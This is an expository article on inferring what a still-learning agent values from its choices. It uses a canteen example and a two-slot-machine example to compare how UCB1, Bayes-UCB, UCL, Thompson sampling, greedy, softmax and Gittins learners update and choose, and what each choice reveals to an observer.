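# Inferring what a learning agent values with UCB and Bayesian models of how it learns

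## Why choices made while learning are hard to read

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL starts with the agent's behaviour and infers the reward function. Economists study nearly the same problem and call it dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

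Most work on inferring an agent's values assumes that the agent already knows what it likes and how to get it. Inference is harder when the agent is still learning, because its choices then reflect curiosity and error as well as preference. To separate these, we have to assume something about how the agent learns. In upper confidence bound (UCB) models, the agent favours options it has tried little, while in Bayesian models it holds probabilistic beliefs and revises them with experience.

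### A canteen with three dishes

Suppose a woman starts a new job and eats every working day at a canteen that serves dumplings, curry and soup. She does not know how much she will enjoy each dish, and the cooking varies, so she learns only a little from a single plate. She faces a multi-armed bandit, which is a repeated choice among fixed options, called arms, that each give a random reward whose average the chooser does not know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine with a single lever (*Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, 2013). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the mathematics to the 1930s and lists ad placement and packet routing among its modern uses.

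Suppose her average enjoyment, on a ten-point scale, is 8 for curry, 6 for dumplings and 3 for soup. A dish's gap is the best average minus its own, so dumplings have a gap of 2 and soup a gap of 5. She knows none of these numbers. On the first day she orders dumplings and likes them. On the second she orders curry, and it comes scorched. Over the next twelve days she has dumplings eight times and soup, which her colleagues keep praising, four times. On day 15 she tries curry again, finds it excellent, and orders it every day through day 20.

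Her regret is the enjoyment she has lost, on average, by not ordering curry from the start. In the notation of Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, it is the sum over arms of the gap times the number of times she chose that arm:

$$R_T = \sum_i \Delta_i\, n_{i,T}$$

Nine plates of dumplings and four bowls of soup cost her 9 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 38 points over twenty lunches.

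Some of that loss was unavoidable because she learns about a dish only by eating it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that bandit problems are hard because the learner's own decisions determine which rewards it sees, so gathering information competes with earning reward. Choosing the dish that looks best so far is called exploitation, and choosing another to learn about it is called exploration. If she had only exploited, she might have given up curry for good after the scorched plate on day 2.

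### The near-optimal agent

An observer, either a colleague or a program that will soon be ordering lunch for her, sees the twenty orders and tries to work out what she likes. The usual IRL methods assume that she already chooses optimally. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the standard problem this way, with demonstrations from an expert whose policy is optimal for some unknown reward.

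Nobody takes strict optimality literally for people. An agent that always chose the best action would never choose anything else, and real records contain plenty of second-best choices; *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls the classical assumption too restrictive for behavioural data for this reason. The common repair is Boltzmann choice, also called softmax. The agent chooses option *a* with a probability that rises exponentially with its value *R(a)*:

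$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta R(a'))}$$

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the perfect chooser. Both literatures use this formula, but Rawat and Rust point out that its users disagree about what the randomness represents. In the economists' models, the agent always chooses perfectly, but partly for temporary reasons that the observer cannot see. In some IRL models the randomness is error, and in others it is a preference for varied behaviour.

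The observer can apply this to the canteen with β = 1. The logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities is then the difference between the two values, so the observer can estimate differences in liking from the order counts, which are nine dumplings, seven curries and four soups. This puts dumplings ahead of curry by log(9/7), about 0.25 points, when curry is actually better by 2. It puts soup 0.56 points below curry, when the true difference is 5. An expert with the learner's tastes and the same β would have ordered curry on seventeen or eighteen of the twenty days and, most likely, never ordered soup. The learner ordered soup four times to find out whether it was any good, but the observer took those orders as evidence that she rather likes it.

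In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) illustrate the same mistake with someone who tries different desk layouts to see what works. A robot that assumes its owner is near-optimal concludes that she likes the layouts she uses most. They also call "inverse reinforcement learning" something of a misnomer, because the usual method inverts the behaviour of an agent that has finished learning, and an agent that is still learning behaves quite differently.

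If her tendencies are fixed, the probability of the whole sequence of lunches is the product of the probabilities of the single choices, so their order carries no information. But the order matters a great deal when she is learning, because six curries in a row at the end of the month are different evidence about what she values than six scattered through it. An observer who only counts her choices misses that difference.

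It is tempting to reply that learning ends, and that a long enough record will drown the early confusion. This is half right. If she goes on eating curry for 200 days, the counts are 187, 9 and 4, and the Boltzmann observer now has the dishes in the correct order. But the estimated gap for dumplings is log(187/9), about 3.0, and after 2,000 days it would be about 5.4. Her taste has not changed since the third week. The estimate keeps growing because the observer treats her failure to order dumplings as fresh evidence each day of how much worse they are, when she simply stopped trying them once she had found something better. (How costly such errors become for a system that acts on them is a separate matter.)

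In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) reject plain Boltzmann noise as a model of exploration. The formula describes an agent that optimises its reward imperfectly, and nothing in it changes with experience. An agent whose β rose over time would explore at random at first and later choose high-reward options more reliably, which is closer to learning. The paper's own approach is to apply the formula to the learner's estimates of the rewards, which get closer to the true rewards over time.

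### Not knowing what one likes, and not knowing what works

The woman in the canteen does not know how much she will enjoy the curry. Her colleague may know that he wants the fastest lunch but still be finding out which of three queues moves quickest. He is uncertain only about which action will get him the outcome he values.

In a bandit, each arm has an unknown average payoff, which the learner estimates by trial. An observer that sees only the choices cannot tell a search for a pleasant dish from a search for a fast queue. The difference matters when the observer uses what it has inferred. If the canteen rearranges its tills, the man will still want a fast queue, but his beliefs about which queue is fast will no longer be useful. An observer that had recorded "likes the left-hand queue" as one of his values would send him to the wrong place.

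Economists usually assume that the agent already knows what works. Under this assumption, called rational expectations, the agent's beliefs about where its actions lead match the real probabilities, which the observer can estimate from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. For example, if the man in the queue spends his first week in the slowest line, an observer who assumes his beliefs are correct must conclude that he likes waiting.

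When an agent's goal is clear, we can use its choices to infer its beliefs instead of its values. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, whose choice of where to aim a serve depends on how they think each direction affects their chance of winning the game. We can safely assume that professionals want to win, so we can set the reward at 1 for a game won and 0 for a game lost. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, we can then infer the players' beliefs from their choices. If both the goal and the beliefs are unknown, the same choices fit many combinations of the two.

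### What the observer sees, and what it may want to know

In most work on learning agents, the observer sees the agent's choices but not its rewards, either because the rewards are private experiences, such as a person's enjoyment of a curry, or because a machine's rewards may not have been logged. For example, Guo and colleagues consider experiments in which a bandit algorithm chose which battery-charging protocol to test next, and a later analyst wants to know how good the alternatives were without running the experiment again. Estimating the average reward of each option, or "arm", from the sequence of choices alone is called the inverse bandit problem. Guo and colleagues were the first to analyze its estimation error mathematically, though Chan and colleagues had used the name three years earlier.

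The best arm is the easiest thing to infer. A program that only has to order her lunch needs only that information, and after day 15 it could do well by copying her choice from the day before.

The ranking is harder to infer, and it becomes useful when the curry runs out. Guo and colleagues note that an observer can rank the arms by how often the learner pulled each one, but this applies to long records of competent learners. After twenty lunches, ranking by count would still have put dumplings first.

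Many decisions also depend on the size of the gaps between options. If curry goes up in price, whether she would rather switch to dumplings depends on how much better she finds the curry, which can't be read from a ranking. An observer also needs the gaps to predict her choices in a new canteen with a different mix of good and bad points.

Finally, the observer may want to infer the learner's current estimates rather than the true values. On day 14 she believed that curry was poor because of one scorched plate. An observer who reconstructed her opinions perfectly that day would still have been wrong about what she enjoys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues split the observer's total error into the distance between its guess and the learner's estimate and the distance between that estimate and the truth. The observer cannot reduce the second distance. If she had never gone back to the curry, nobody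 could have discovered from her choices that she would love it.

Which of these to infer depends on the purpose. Someone predicting tomorrow's order needs her current estimates, while an assistant trying to improve her lunches needs the true values, and might do better to suggest the curry than to keep watching. People seem to pay attention to what a learner knows without being told to. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) collected remarks from people who watched a reinforcement-learning agent, and found 36 inferences about what the agent had learned and 23 about its goals.

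No method can infer the overall level of the woman's enjoyment from her choices. Suppose a better cook arrives and every dish becomes two points more enjoyable. The gaps between dishes stay the same, and so does every comparison she makes. In the Boltzmann formula, the increase multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(2β), which cancels. The observer therefore cannot tell whether she loves this canteen or merely tolerates it. Researchers handle this by convention. Guo and colleagues either tell the observer the value of the best arm, though not which arm it is, or have it estimate only the gaps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of all the rewards. The scale is also ambiguous, because doubling every value and halving β leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. The observer can therefore determine the sizes of the gaps only if β is known.

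For a learner, the cancellation holds only if her expectations move along with the rewards. If she arrived convinced that canteen food is worth 5, and every dish now turned out to be worth 8 or more, she might stay with the first one she tried and never look further. Her choices would then reflect her starting beliefs, and an observer who knew those beliefs could learn something about the absolute level of the rewards.

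### Observation during learning

The idea of inferring an agent's rewards by watching it learn is as old as the field. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) presented AI researchers with the problem of inferring rewards. He asked whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning" (quoted by Guo and colleagues). Most of the research that followed used observations made after learning.

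That choice had a drawback, which is easiest to see in a bandit. A perfect expert in the canteen eats curry every day. The observer learns only that curry is at least as good as the other dishes; soup might be nearly as good or inedible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the general point to the same paper by Russell. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not make the reward function identifiable, meaning that no amount of such data would determine it. Boltzmann noise gets round this by making the expert sometimes choose worse options, since the more rarely an option is chosen, the worse it must be. But this works only to the extent that people's lapses follow the formula.

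A learner provides a different kind of information, because she has to try bad options to find out that they are bad. Guo and colleagues use the point at which she gives up on an option to infer how bad it is. Someone who drops soup after four bowls probably found it much worse than the alternatives, while someone who still goes back to it after forty must have found them close in value. So the exploration that misled the Boltzmann observer could in principle let a better observer infer how far apart the options are in value, as well as how they rank. But to convert "four bowls" into a number of points, the observer has to know how much disappointment it takes to make her stop, and that depends on her rule for learning and choosing.

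## How UCB learners and Bayesian learners update and choose

A learner's behaviour depends on two rules. Its update rule turns the rewards it has received into an estimate of each arm, and its choice rule turns those estimates into the next pull. UCB is a choice rule that picks the arm with the highest sum of estimate and exploration bonus. Bayesian updating is an update rule that starts with beliefs about each arm and revises them by the laws of probability as rewards come in. One learner can therefore use both. For example, the algorithm in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023) scores each arm by its average value under the learner's current beliefs plus the width of a confidence interval.

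The narrower contrast that matters to an observer is between a Bayesian learner and the UCB learner that Guo and colleagues study, which has no prior beliefs and adds its bonus to the plain average of past rewards. A Bayesian learner starts with prior beliefs and may choose with a bonus, without one, by a random draw or by planning ahead.

Two slot machines, A and B, can illustrate most of these rules. Each pull pays either 1 or 0. An experimenter chose the learner's first twelve pulls, and A paid out on six of ten while B paid out on one of two. The learner now chooses for itself.

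### Averages plus a bonus

The best-known UCB rule is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed for rewards between 0 and 1. The learner pulls every arm once and from then on takes the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has pulled it, and *t* is the total number of pulls. In the example *t* is 12. Arm A scores 0.6 + 0.705 = 1.305 and arm B scores 0.5 + 1.576 = 2.076, so UCB1 takes B.

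Only the order of the two numbers matters. Neither is a sensible forecast, since no arm can give a reward above 1. The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality that limits how far an average of *n* rewards is likely to be from the true mean. The chance that an arm's average lies more than one bonus below its true mean is at most $t^{-4}$, which on the twelfth pull is 1 in 20,736. UCB1 is thus very optimistic about an arm it has rarely tried. If the optimism is justified, the learner earns a good reward, and if not, the extra pull shrinks the bonus.

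An arm's bonus falls each time the learner pulls it and rises slowly while the learner pulls other arms. The learner therefore never abandons an arm for good, but it pulls a bad one less and less often. Auer and colleagues proved that after *n* rounds the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm is at most $8 \ln n / \Delta^2$ plus a small constant, where Δ is the arm's gap. For a gap of 0.5 and a thousand rounds, the limit is about 225 pulls. Halving the gap roughly quadruples it. An observer can use this dependence on the gap over a whole sequence of choices.

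UCB1 has no free parameters. *Kullback–Leibler Upper Confidence Bounds* (2012) contrasts UCB on this point with the older Bayesian approach, noting that UCB needs no discount factor, no knowledge of how many rounds remain and no prior. Other versions do let the modeller adjust the bonus:

- Kaufmann (2012), in *Un point de vue bayésien pour des algorithmes de bandits plus performants*, writes it as $\sqrt{\alpha \ln t / 2n_i}$, which gives UCB1 when α is 4.
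- Guo and colleagues use $\sqrt{2(T^\alpha - 1)/(\alpha n_i)}$, where *T* is the total number of rounds and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means more exploration, and as α approaches 0 the numerator becomes $2 \ln T$.
- Auer and colleagues also tried a variant, UCB1-Tuned, that replaces the bonus with $\sqrt{(\ln t / n_i)\,\min(1/4, V_i)}$, where $V_i$ is an upper estimate of the variance of the arm's rewards. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all their experiments, though they could not prove a limit on its regret.

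An outside observer can compute UCB1's bonus, because it depends only on how often the learner has pulled each arm. The observer can't do this for the tuned variant once an arm has enough pulls for $V_i$ to drop below 1/4, because the bonus then depends on rewards that the observer never sees.

### Updating a belief

A Bayesian learner describes what it thinks of an arm with a probability distribution over the arm's true average. The distribution it starts with is the prior, and the one it holds after taking its experience into account is the posterior. For arms that pay 1 or 0, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters behave like tallies of successes and failures:

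$$\text{Beta}(a, b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a + \text{successes},\; b + \text{failures}), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The uniform prior, Beta(1,1), treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A learner that starts from it ends the twelve dictated pulls with Beta(7,5) for arm A, which has a mean of 7/12, or about 0.583, and Beta(2,2) for arm B, which has a mean of 0.5. The prior pulls the estimate for arm A slightly from its observed average of 0.6 towards 0.5.

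The update hardly changes when a pull has more than two possible outcomes. *Adaptive Sampling for Estimating Distributions* (2020) uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the Beta, and adds 1 to the count for the outcome the chosen arm just produced.

Rewards on a continuous scale, such as the enjoyment of a lunch, call for a different formula. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, by Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, assumes that each reward is the arm's true average plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of known standard deviation $\sigma_s$. The learner's prior for each arm is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. After *n* rewards with average $\bar{m}$, the posterior has mean and standard deviation

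$$\mu = \frac{\delta^2 \mu_0 + n\bar{m}}{\delta^2 + n}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + n}}, \qquad \text{where } \delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

The prior counts as $\delta^2$ imaginary rewards, each equal to $\mu_0$. Suppose the woman in the canteen expects any dish to be worth about 5 points, give or take 2, and individual plates of the same dish also vary by about 2. Then $\delta^2$ is 1, and her prior expectation counts as much as one plate she has eaten. If her first dumplings are worth 7, she rates dumplings at 6. If the scorched curry is worth 2, she rates curry at 3.5. She rates soup at 5 until she tries it.

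A Bayesian learner need not remember more than a UCB1 learner does, which is the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, points out that the posterior depends on experience only through these two numbers for a broad class of reward distributions, including 1-or-0 rewards and Gaussian rewards with known variance. The Bayesian learner also has a prior, which the observer usually does not know.

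The prior can also link arms. A diner who believes that one cook makes both the curry and the soup will think less of the soup after a scorched curry, even without tasting it. Reverdy and colleagues let the prior correlate arms that are close together in space. A correct link speeds up learning, but if the learner wrongly believes that two very different arms are the same and tries the worse one first, it will underrate the better one. In UCB1, by contrast, a reward from one arm never changes the average recorded for another.

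### Choosing from a belief

The simplest choice rule is to take the arm with the highest posterior mean. A greedy Bayesian follows this rule, so it compares 0.583 with 0.5 and takes A. Choosing greedily is a poor way to learn. After her first two lunches, the woman rates dumplings at 6, soup at 5 and curry at 3.5. If she is greedy, she will keep ordering dumplings unless bad plates lower their rating below 5, so she may never taste the soup or go back to the curry.

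A softmax learner applies the Boltzmann formula to the posterior means, so it sometimes chooses the arm it rates lower. With β at 1 it chooses B with probability 0.48, and with β at 10 with probability 0.30. This randomness produces exploration, but it doesn't depend on how uncertain the learner is about each arm. If B's mean of 0.5 were based on two hundred pulls instead of two, the probabilities would be the same.

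#### An optimistic quantile

Bayes-UCB brings uncertainty back in by judging each arm on an optimistic reading of the posterior. Kaufmann, Cappe and Garivier (2012), in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems*, proposed scoring each arm by an upper quantile, meaning a value that the learner believes the arm's true average is unlikely to exceed. In Kaufmann's later version, the score is the quantile at level

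$$1 - \frac{1}{t(\ln t)^c}$$

where *c* is a constant that the modeller sets. As the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, using an upper quantile in place of the mean supplies the optimism that the bonus supplies in ordinary UCB.

With *c* at 0 and *t* at 12, Bayes-UCB finds the value for each arm that has eleven-twelfths of its belief below it, which is 0.771 for arm A and 0.823 for arm B. It chooses B, as UCB1 does, but by a margin of 0.05 rather than 0.77. UCB1 allows an error probability of only 1 in 20,736 and must do so for any rewards between 0 and 1, whereas Bayes-UCB allows a probability of 1 in 12 under its own beliefs and assumes that every reward is 0 or 1. Two UCB learners can therefore differ greatly in how much they explore.

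Kaufmann proved that a slight variant of Bayes-UCB achieves the best possible long-run rate of regret for any prior that rules out no possible value of an arm's average, so the prior does little harm in the long run. Early on, it can matter a good deal. Reverdy and colleagues warn that a learner who starts out confident and wrong may do much worse than one with no opinion. An observer with a short record is likely to be seeing only this early period.

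#### The upper credible limit

Reverdy and colleagues adapted Bayes-UCB to Gaussian rewards and called the result the upper credible limit (UCL) rule. Each arm's score is

$$Q_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\, \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{Kt}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, *t* is the current round number, and *K* is a constant, set at about 4.13 for the proofs. The score is the posterior mean plus a bonus proportional to the learner's uncertainty. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) reviews the rule and says that a major advantage of the rule is its ability to use prior knowledge, and that Gaussian rewards made it easier to model human decisions.

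On day 3 in the canteen, $\Phi^{-1}$ is 1.40. Dumplings score 6 + 1.98 = 7.98, soup scores 5 + 2.80 = 7.80 and curry scores 3.5 + 1.98 = 5.48, so she orders dumplings again. Suppose the second plate is worth 6, which leaves her rating at 6 but makes her surer of it. On day 4 dumplings score 7.79 and soup scores 8.10, so she tries the soup. She switches because she has become more certain about the dumplings and the multiplier has risen a little with another day, although she has learned nothing new about the soup.

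The published proofs for UCL wrongly treated the number of times the learner picks an arm as independent of the rewards, although the learner's choices depend on them. Reverdy and colleagues later repaired the proofs by replacing $Kt$ with $Kt^a$, with $a$ greater than 4/3. This change makes the learner explore somewhat more, though with $a$ just above 4/3 the woman would still order the same two dishes.

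When the learner has no prior opinion, meaning $\sigma_0$ is very large, $\mu_i$ becomes the plain average and the UCL bonus stays below an expression that closely resembles UCB1's. The Bayesian update then makes almost no difference to behaviour. UCL departs from UCB1 mainly when the learner starts with expectations, and the difference is largest for arms it has never tried. UCB1 has no average for these arms, so it has to pull each one once, which it cannot finish doing if there are more arms than rounds. A UCL learner can skip an arm that it expects to be bad.

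For people, whose choices are noisy, Reverdy and colleagues use a stochastic version that applies softmax to the scores $Q_i$ instead of taking the highest. Such a learner explores in two ways at once, through the bonus and through the noise. (How well this describes people is a question for later.)

#### One draw per arm

Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and, according to Kaufmann, was the first bandit algorithm. The learner draws a random value from its posterior for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best.

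In the example, a draw from Beta(2,2) exceeds a given value *x* with probability $1 - 3x^2 + 2x^3$. Averaging this over arm A's posterior, Beta(7,5), for which the average of $x^2$ is 14/39 and that of $x^3$ is 3/13, gives

$$1 - 3\cdot\tfrac{14}{39} + 2\cdot\tfrac{3}{13} = \tfrac{5}{13} \approx 0.38$$

So the learner takes B five times in thirteen, although it rates A higher. Unlike a softmax learner with a fixed β, it chooses more consistently as its beliefs become more certain. Its draws then cluster around the posterior means, so it picks the better arm nearly every time.

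Thompson sampling and greedy choice differ in how many posterior draws the learner averages for each arm before comparing arms. Chan and colleagues simulated learners that average several draws. One draw gives ordinary Thompson sampling, thirty give something close to greedy choice, and infinitely many give the posterior mean, which makes the choice fully greedy.

In Kaufmann's simulations, Bayes-UCB and Thompson sampling earned about the same reward, with each slightly ahead in some cases. A learner's reward is therefore a poor guide to which of the two rules it follows. But given the same history, Bayes-UCB always makes the same choice, except when options tie, while Thompson sampling's choice can vary.

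#### Planning ahead

None of these rules calculates how much a piece of information will be worth later. A fully rational Bayesian would, because a pull that reveals a good arm helps the learner in every later round, and helps more when more rounds remain. In 1979 John Gittins showed how to do this for a learner that has endless rounds ahead and discounts later rewards, counting a reward for less the further off it is. His solution gives each arm a number, the Gittins index, and the learner pulls the arm with the highest index.

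Suppose the learner can always fall back on an arm with a known reward λ. It takes that reward from the start if λ is high, but tries the uncertain arm first if λ is low. The uncertain arm's index is the value of λ at which the learner is indifferent between these two choices.

If only two pulls remain and the learner does not discount, a first pull of B earns 0.5 on average. Half the time it succeeds, which raises B's mean to 0.6, and the learner pulls B again. Otherwise B's mean falls to 0.4 and the learner takes the sure payment λ. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5λ, which equals the 2λ from two sure payments when λ is 0.533, so B's index is 0.533. The same calculation gives A an index of 0.595. B's index exceeds its posterior mean by 0.033 and A's by only 0.012, because there is more left to learn about B. A's index is still higher, so the planner takes A. With a long future and little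 discounting, B's index overtakes A's and the planner takes B.

Reverdy and colleagues list two drawbacks of exact Gittins indices: they are hard to compute, and they don't explain why the best policy looks as it does. They also cite Banks and Sundaram's result that no index of this kind gives the best policy in general when switching arms has a cost. For a fixed number of rounds, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, in *On the efficiency of Bayesian bandit algorithms*, treat the problem as a planning task that a computer can solve if the number of rounds is moderate. Their solution outperformed its competitors in simulation.

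### The combinations side by side

| Learner | What it keeps for each arm | How it chooses | Free parameters | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | Average reward and number of pulls | Highest average plus $\sqrt{2 \ln t / n}$ | None (some versions add a weight on the bonus) | B (2.076 against 1.305) |
| Bayes-UCB | Posterior | Highest upper quantile | Prior; constant *c* | B (0.823 against 0.771, with *c* = 0) |
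| UCL | Gaussian posterior | Highest upper credible limit, or softmax over the limits | Prior mean and spread; reward noise; *K*; softmax temperature if stochastic | Made for Gaussian rewards |
| Thompson sampling | Posterior | Highest single draw | Prior | B with probability 5/13 |
| Greedy Bayesian | Posterior | Highest mean | Prior | A (0.583 against 0.5) |
| Softmax Bayesian | Posterior | Probability rises exponentially with the mean | Prior; β | B with probability 0.48 (β = 1) |
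| Gittins planner | Posterior | Highest index | Prior; discount factor | A if the future is short, B if it is long and weighs heavily |

Someone who simulates a learner can choose its free parameters. Chan and colleagues gave their learners a uniform Beta(1,1) prior, set *K* to 4 for UCL, and gave the Gittins planner a discount factor of 0.9 because that setting performed best. An observer of a real learner has to know these parameters, guess them, or estimate them along with what the learner values. UCB1 has the fewest unknowns, which is part of its appeal as a model, but a real person may not behave like it.

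### What one choice tells an observer

Now suppose that an observer knows that the learner has pulled A ten times and B twice, but not what either arm paid. The learner makes its thirteenth pull. Because the experimenter dictated the first twelve, their pattern reveals nothing about the rewards. (A UCB1 learner left to itself would never have reached these counts with these results, since it would have gone back to B sooner.)

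If the learner uses UCB1, the observer can calculate the bonuses from the counts, which give 0.705 for A and 1.576 for B. If the learner takes B, then B's average plus 1.576 was at least A's average plus 0.705, so A's average exceeds B's by at most 0.871, the difference between the bonuses. If the learner takes A, A's average exceeds B's by at least 0.871.

A UCB1 learner reveals far more about its experience by choosing A than by choosing B. Ten pulls of A can yield zero to ten successes and two pulls of B zero to two, which makes 33 possible pairs. A's success rate exceeds B's by 0.871 or more in only two of them, where B failed both times and A succeeded nine or ten times. Choosing A therefore leaves only those two pairs possible, while choosing B leaves the other 31.

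A greedy Bayesian rates the option it takes at least as high as the other. With uniform priors, A comes out ahead in fifteen of the 33 possible pairs of results, B in fifteen, and they tie in three, so either choice rules out roughly half the possibilities. The learner compares posterior means, not observed averages. If A paid out nine times in ten and B both times, B has the better average, but the greedy Bayesian takes A because two successes don't move its estimate of B far enough from the prior.

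A learner using Thompson sampling, by contrast, can choose B after almost any history, so the choice rules out almost no histories and only makes some more likely than others.

To quantify these differences, suppose that the observer also begins with uniform beliefs about each arm's success rate, which makes all 33 pairs equally likely. The observer can then use the choice and the learner's rule to calculate how much the chosen arm's true success rate is expected to exceed the other's.

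| Learner | Chance of taking A | Expected lead of A if it takes A | Expected lead of B if it takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 6% | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Bayes-UCB (*c* = 0) | 36% | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Greedy Bayesian (ties broken at random) | 50% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The same pull of B is evidence of a lead of 0.27 if the learner is greedy, but of almost nothing if it uses UCB1. A UCB1 learner was nearly certain to pull B whatever it had seen, because it had tried B so little. Its pull of A is stronger evidence than a pull by any other learner in the table, because A had to overcome a large handicap. The size of that handicap depends on the version of UCB. UCB1-Tuned lowers the threshold in this example from 0.871 to 0.308, so an observer who knows only that the learner "uses UCB" can't yet interpret its choice.

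UCL can be inverted in the same way, because its Gaussian bonus, like UCB1's, depends on the number of pulls and not on the rewards. An observer who knows the woman's prior and the size of the noise can calculate her bonuses for each day. On day 3 she chose dumplings over the untried soup, so her rating of dumplings was at least 5.82, and her first plate was worth at least 6.6. On day 4 she switched to soup, so her rating of dumplings was at most 6.31, and her two plates averaged at most 7.0.

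Both conclusions concern the actual level of her enjoyment, which an observer can never infer from UCB1 choices. Here the observer can infer it from her choices between soup and dumplings. She has not tasted the soup, so her rating of it is still her prior mean of 5, and she compares the dumplings with that fixed number each time. Her order on day 3 shows only that her first plate beat her prior mean by at least 1.6 points, so if the observer has that mean wrong by a point, the limit of 6.6 is wrong by a point too.

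## Recovering value differences from a UCB learner

An expert who always pulls the best arm reveals nothing about how much worse the other arms are. A learner does pull the worse arms, but this helps the observer only if the number of times it pulls each one depends on how much worse that arm is.

Guo and colleagues use a rule called explore-then-commit to show that low regret alone does not make the sizes of the gaps between arms recoverable. The learner pulls arms at random for on the order of $T^{2/3}$ rounds, where *T* is the total number of rounds, and then pulls the arm with the highest average for the rest. With 10,000 rounds, it would explore for about 464 and commit for the other 9,536. This is a reasonable way to learn, since its regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ on any bandit and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But the learner fixes the length of the exploration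 before it sees any rewards, and an arm far worse than the best gets about as many pulls as a close second. The observer can therefore tell which arm had the highest average, but not how far ahead it was.

### Counting pulls

A UCB learner's exploration does depend on the gaps, since in the long run it pulls an inferior arm a number of times proportional to $\log T / \Delta^2$. The obvious way to estimate the gap is to turn this relation round:

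$$\hat{\Delta}_i = C_0 \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n_{i,T}}}$$

Here $n_{i,T}$ is the arm's final number of pulls and $C_0$ is a constant the observer picks. This is appealing because the observer would only need to know that the learner's pulls follow this general pattern, not the learner's exact rule.

Guo and colleagues show that this estimate does not converge to the true gap, however long the record is. If the learner actually pulls the arm $c \log T/\Delta^2$ times, the logarithms in the formula cancel and the estimate is $(C_0/\sqrt{c})\,\Delta$. If the observer's constant $C_0$ is a fifth too large, the estimate is also a fifth too large, whether the record covers a thousand rounds or a billion.

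The simulations used four values of $C_0$ between 0.2 and 1.5. For an arm that a learner pulls 60 times in 10,000 rounds, the estimated gap would range from 0.08 to 0.59 across those values, and the observer can't tell from the pull count which $C_0$ is right.

### Two limits on one gap

When a UCB learner chooses the worse arm, the choice gives only an upper limit on how far ahead the best arm's average is. To get a lower limit, the observer also needs a choice of the best arm, made when the averages and bonuses are nearly the same as they were for the first choice. Guo and colleagues find such a pair of choices at the point where the learner switches away from the worse arm.

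Their version of the bonus, at its least exploratory setting, is

$$C(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n}}$$

They call it a confidence width, and the observer can calculate it for any arm from its number of pulls *n*. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the arm with the most pulls as the learner's favourite.
2. For each other arm, find the last pull after which the learner goes back to the favourite at least once. This is the arm's switching round.
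3. Count how often the learner had pulled each of the two arms by then, and calculate the two widths.
4. Subtract the favourite's width from the other arm's width. The result is the estimated gap.

To see why this works, write $m_i$ and $n_i$ for the worse arm's average and number of pulls just before the switching round, and $m_*$ and $n_*$ for the favourite's. The learner chose the worse arm, so its score was at least as high as the favourite's:

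$$m_i + C(n_i) \ge m_* + C(n_*) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_* - m_i \le C(n_i) - C(n_*)$$

When the learner next pulls the favourite, the worse arm has had one more pull and has a slightly different average, $m_i'$. This time the favourite's score is at least as high:

$$m_* + C(n_*) \ge m_i' + C(n_i + 1) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_* - m_i' \ge C(n_i + 1) - C(n_*)$$

The favourite's average and width are the same in both lines because the learner did not pull it in between. The learner may have pulled a third arm, but that would not change these numbers. The upper and lower limits therefore differ only by the effect of a single pull.

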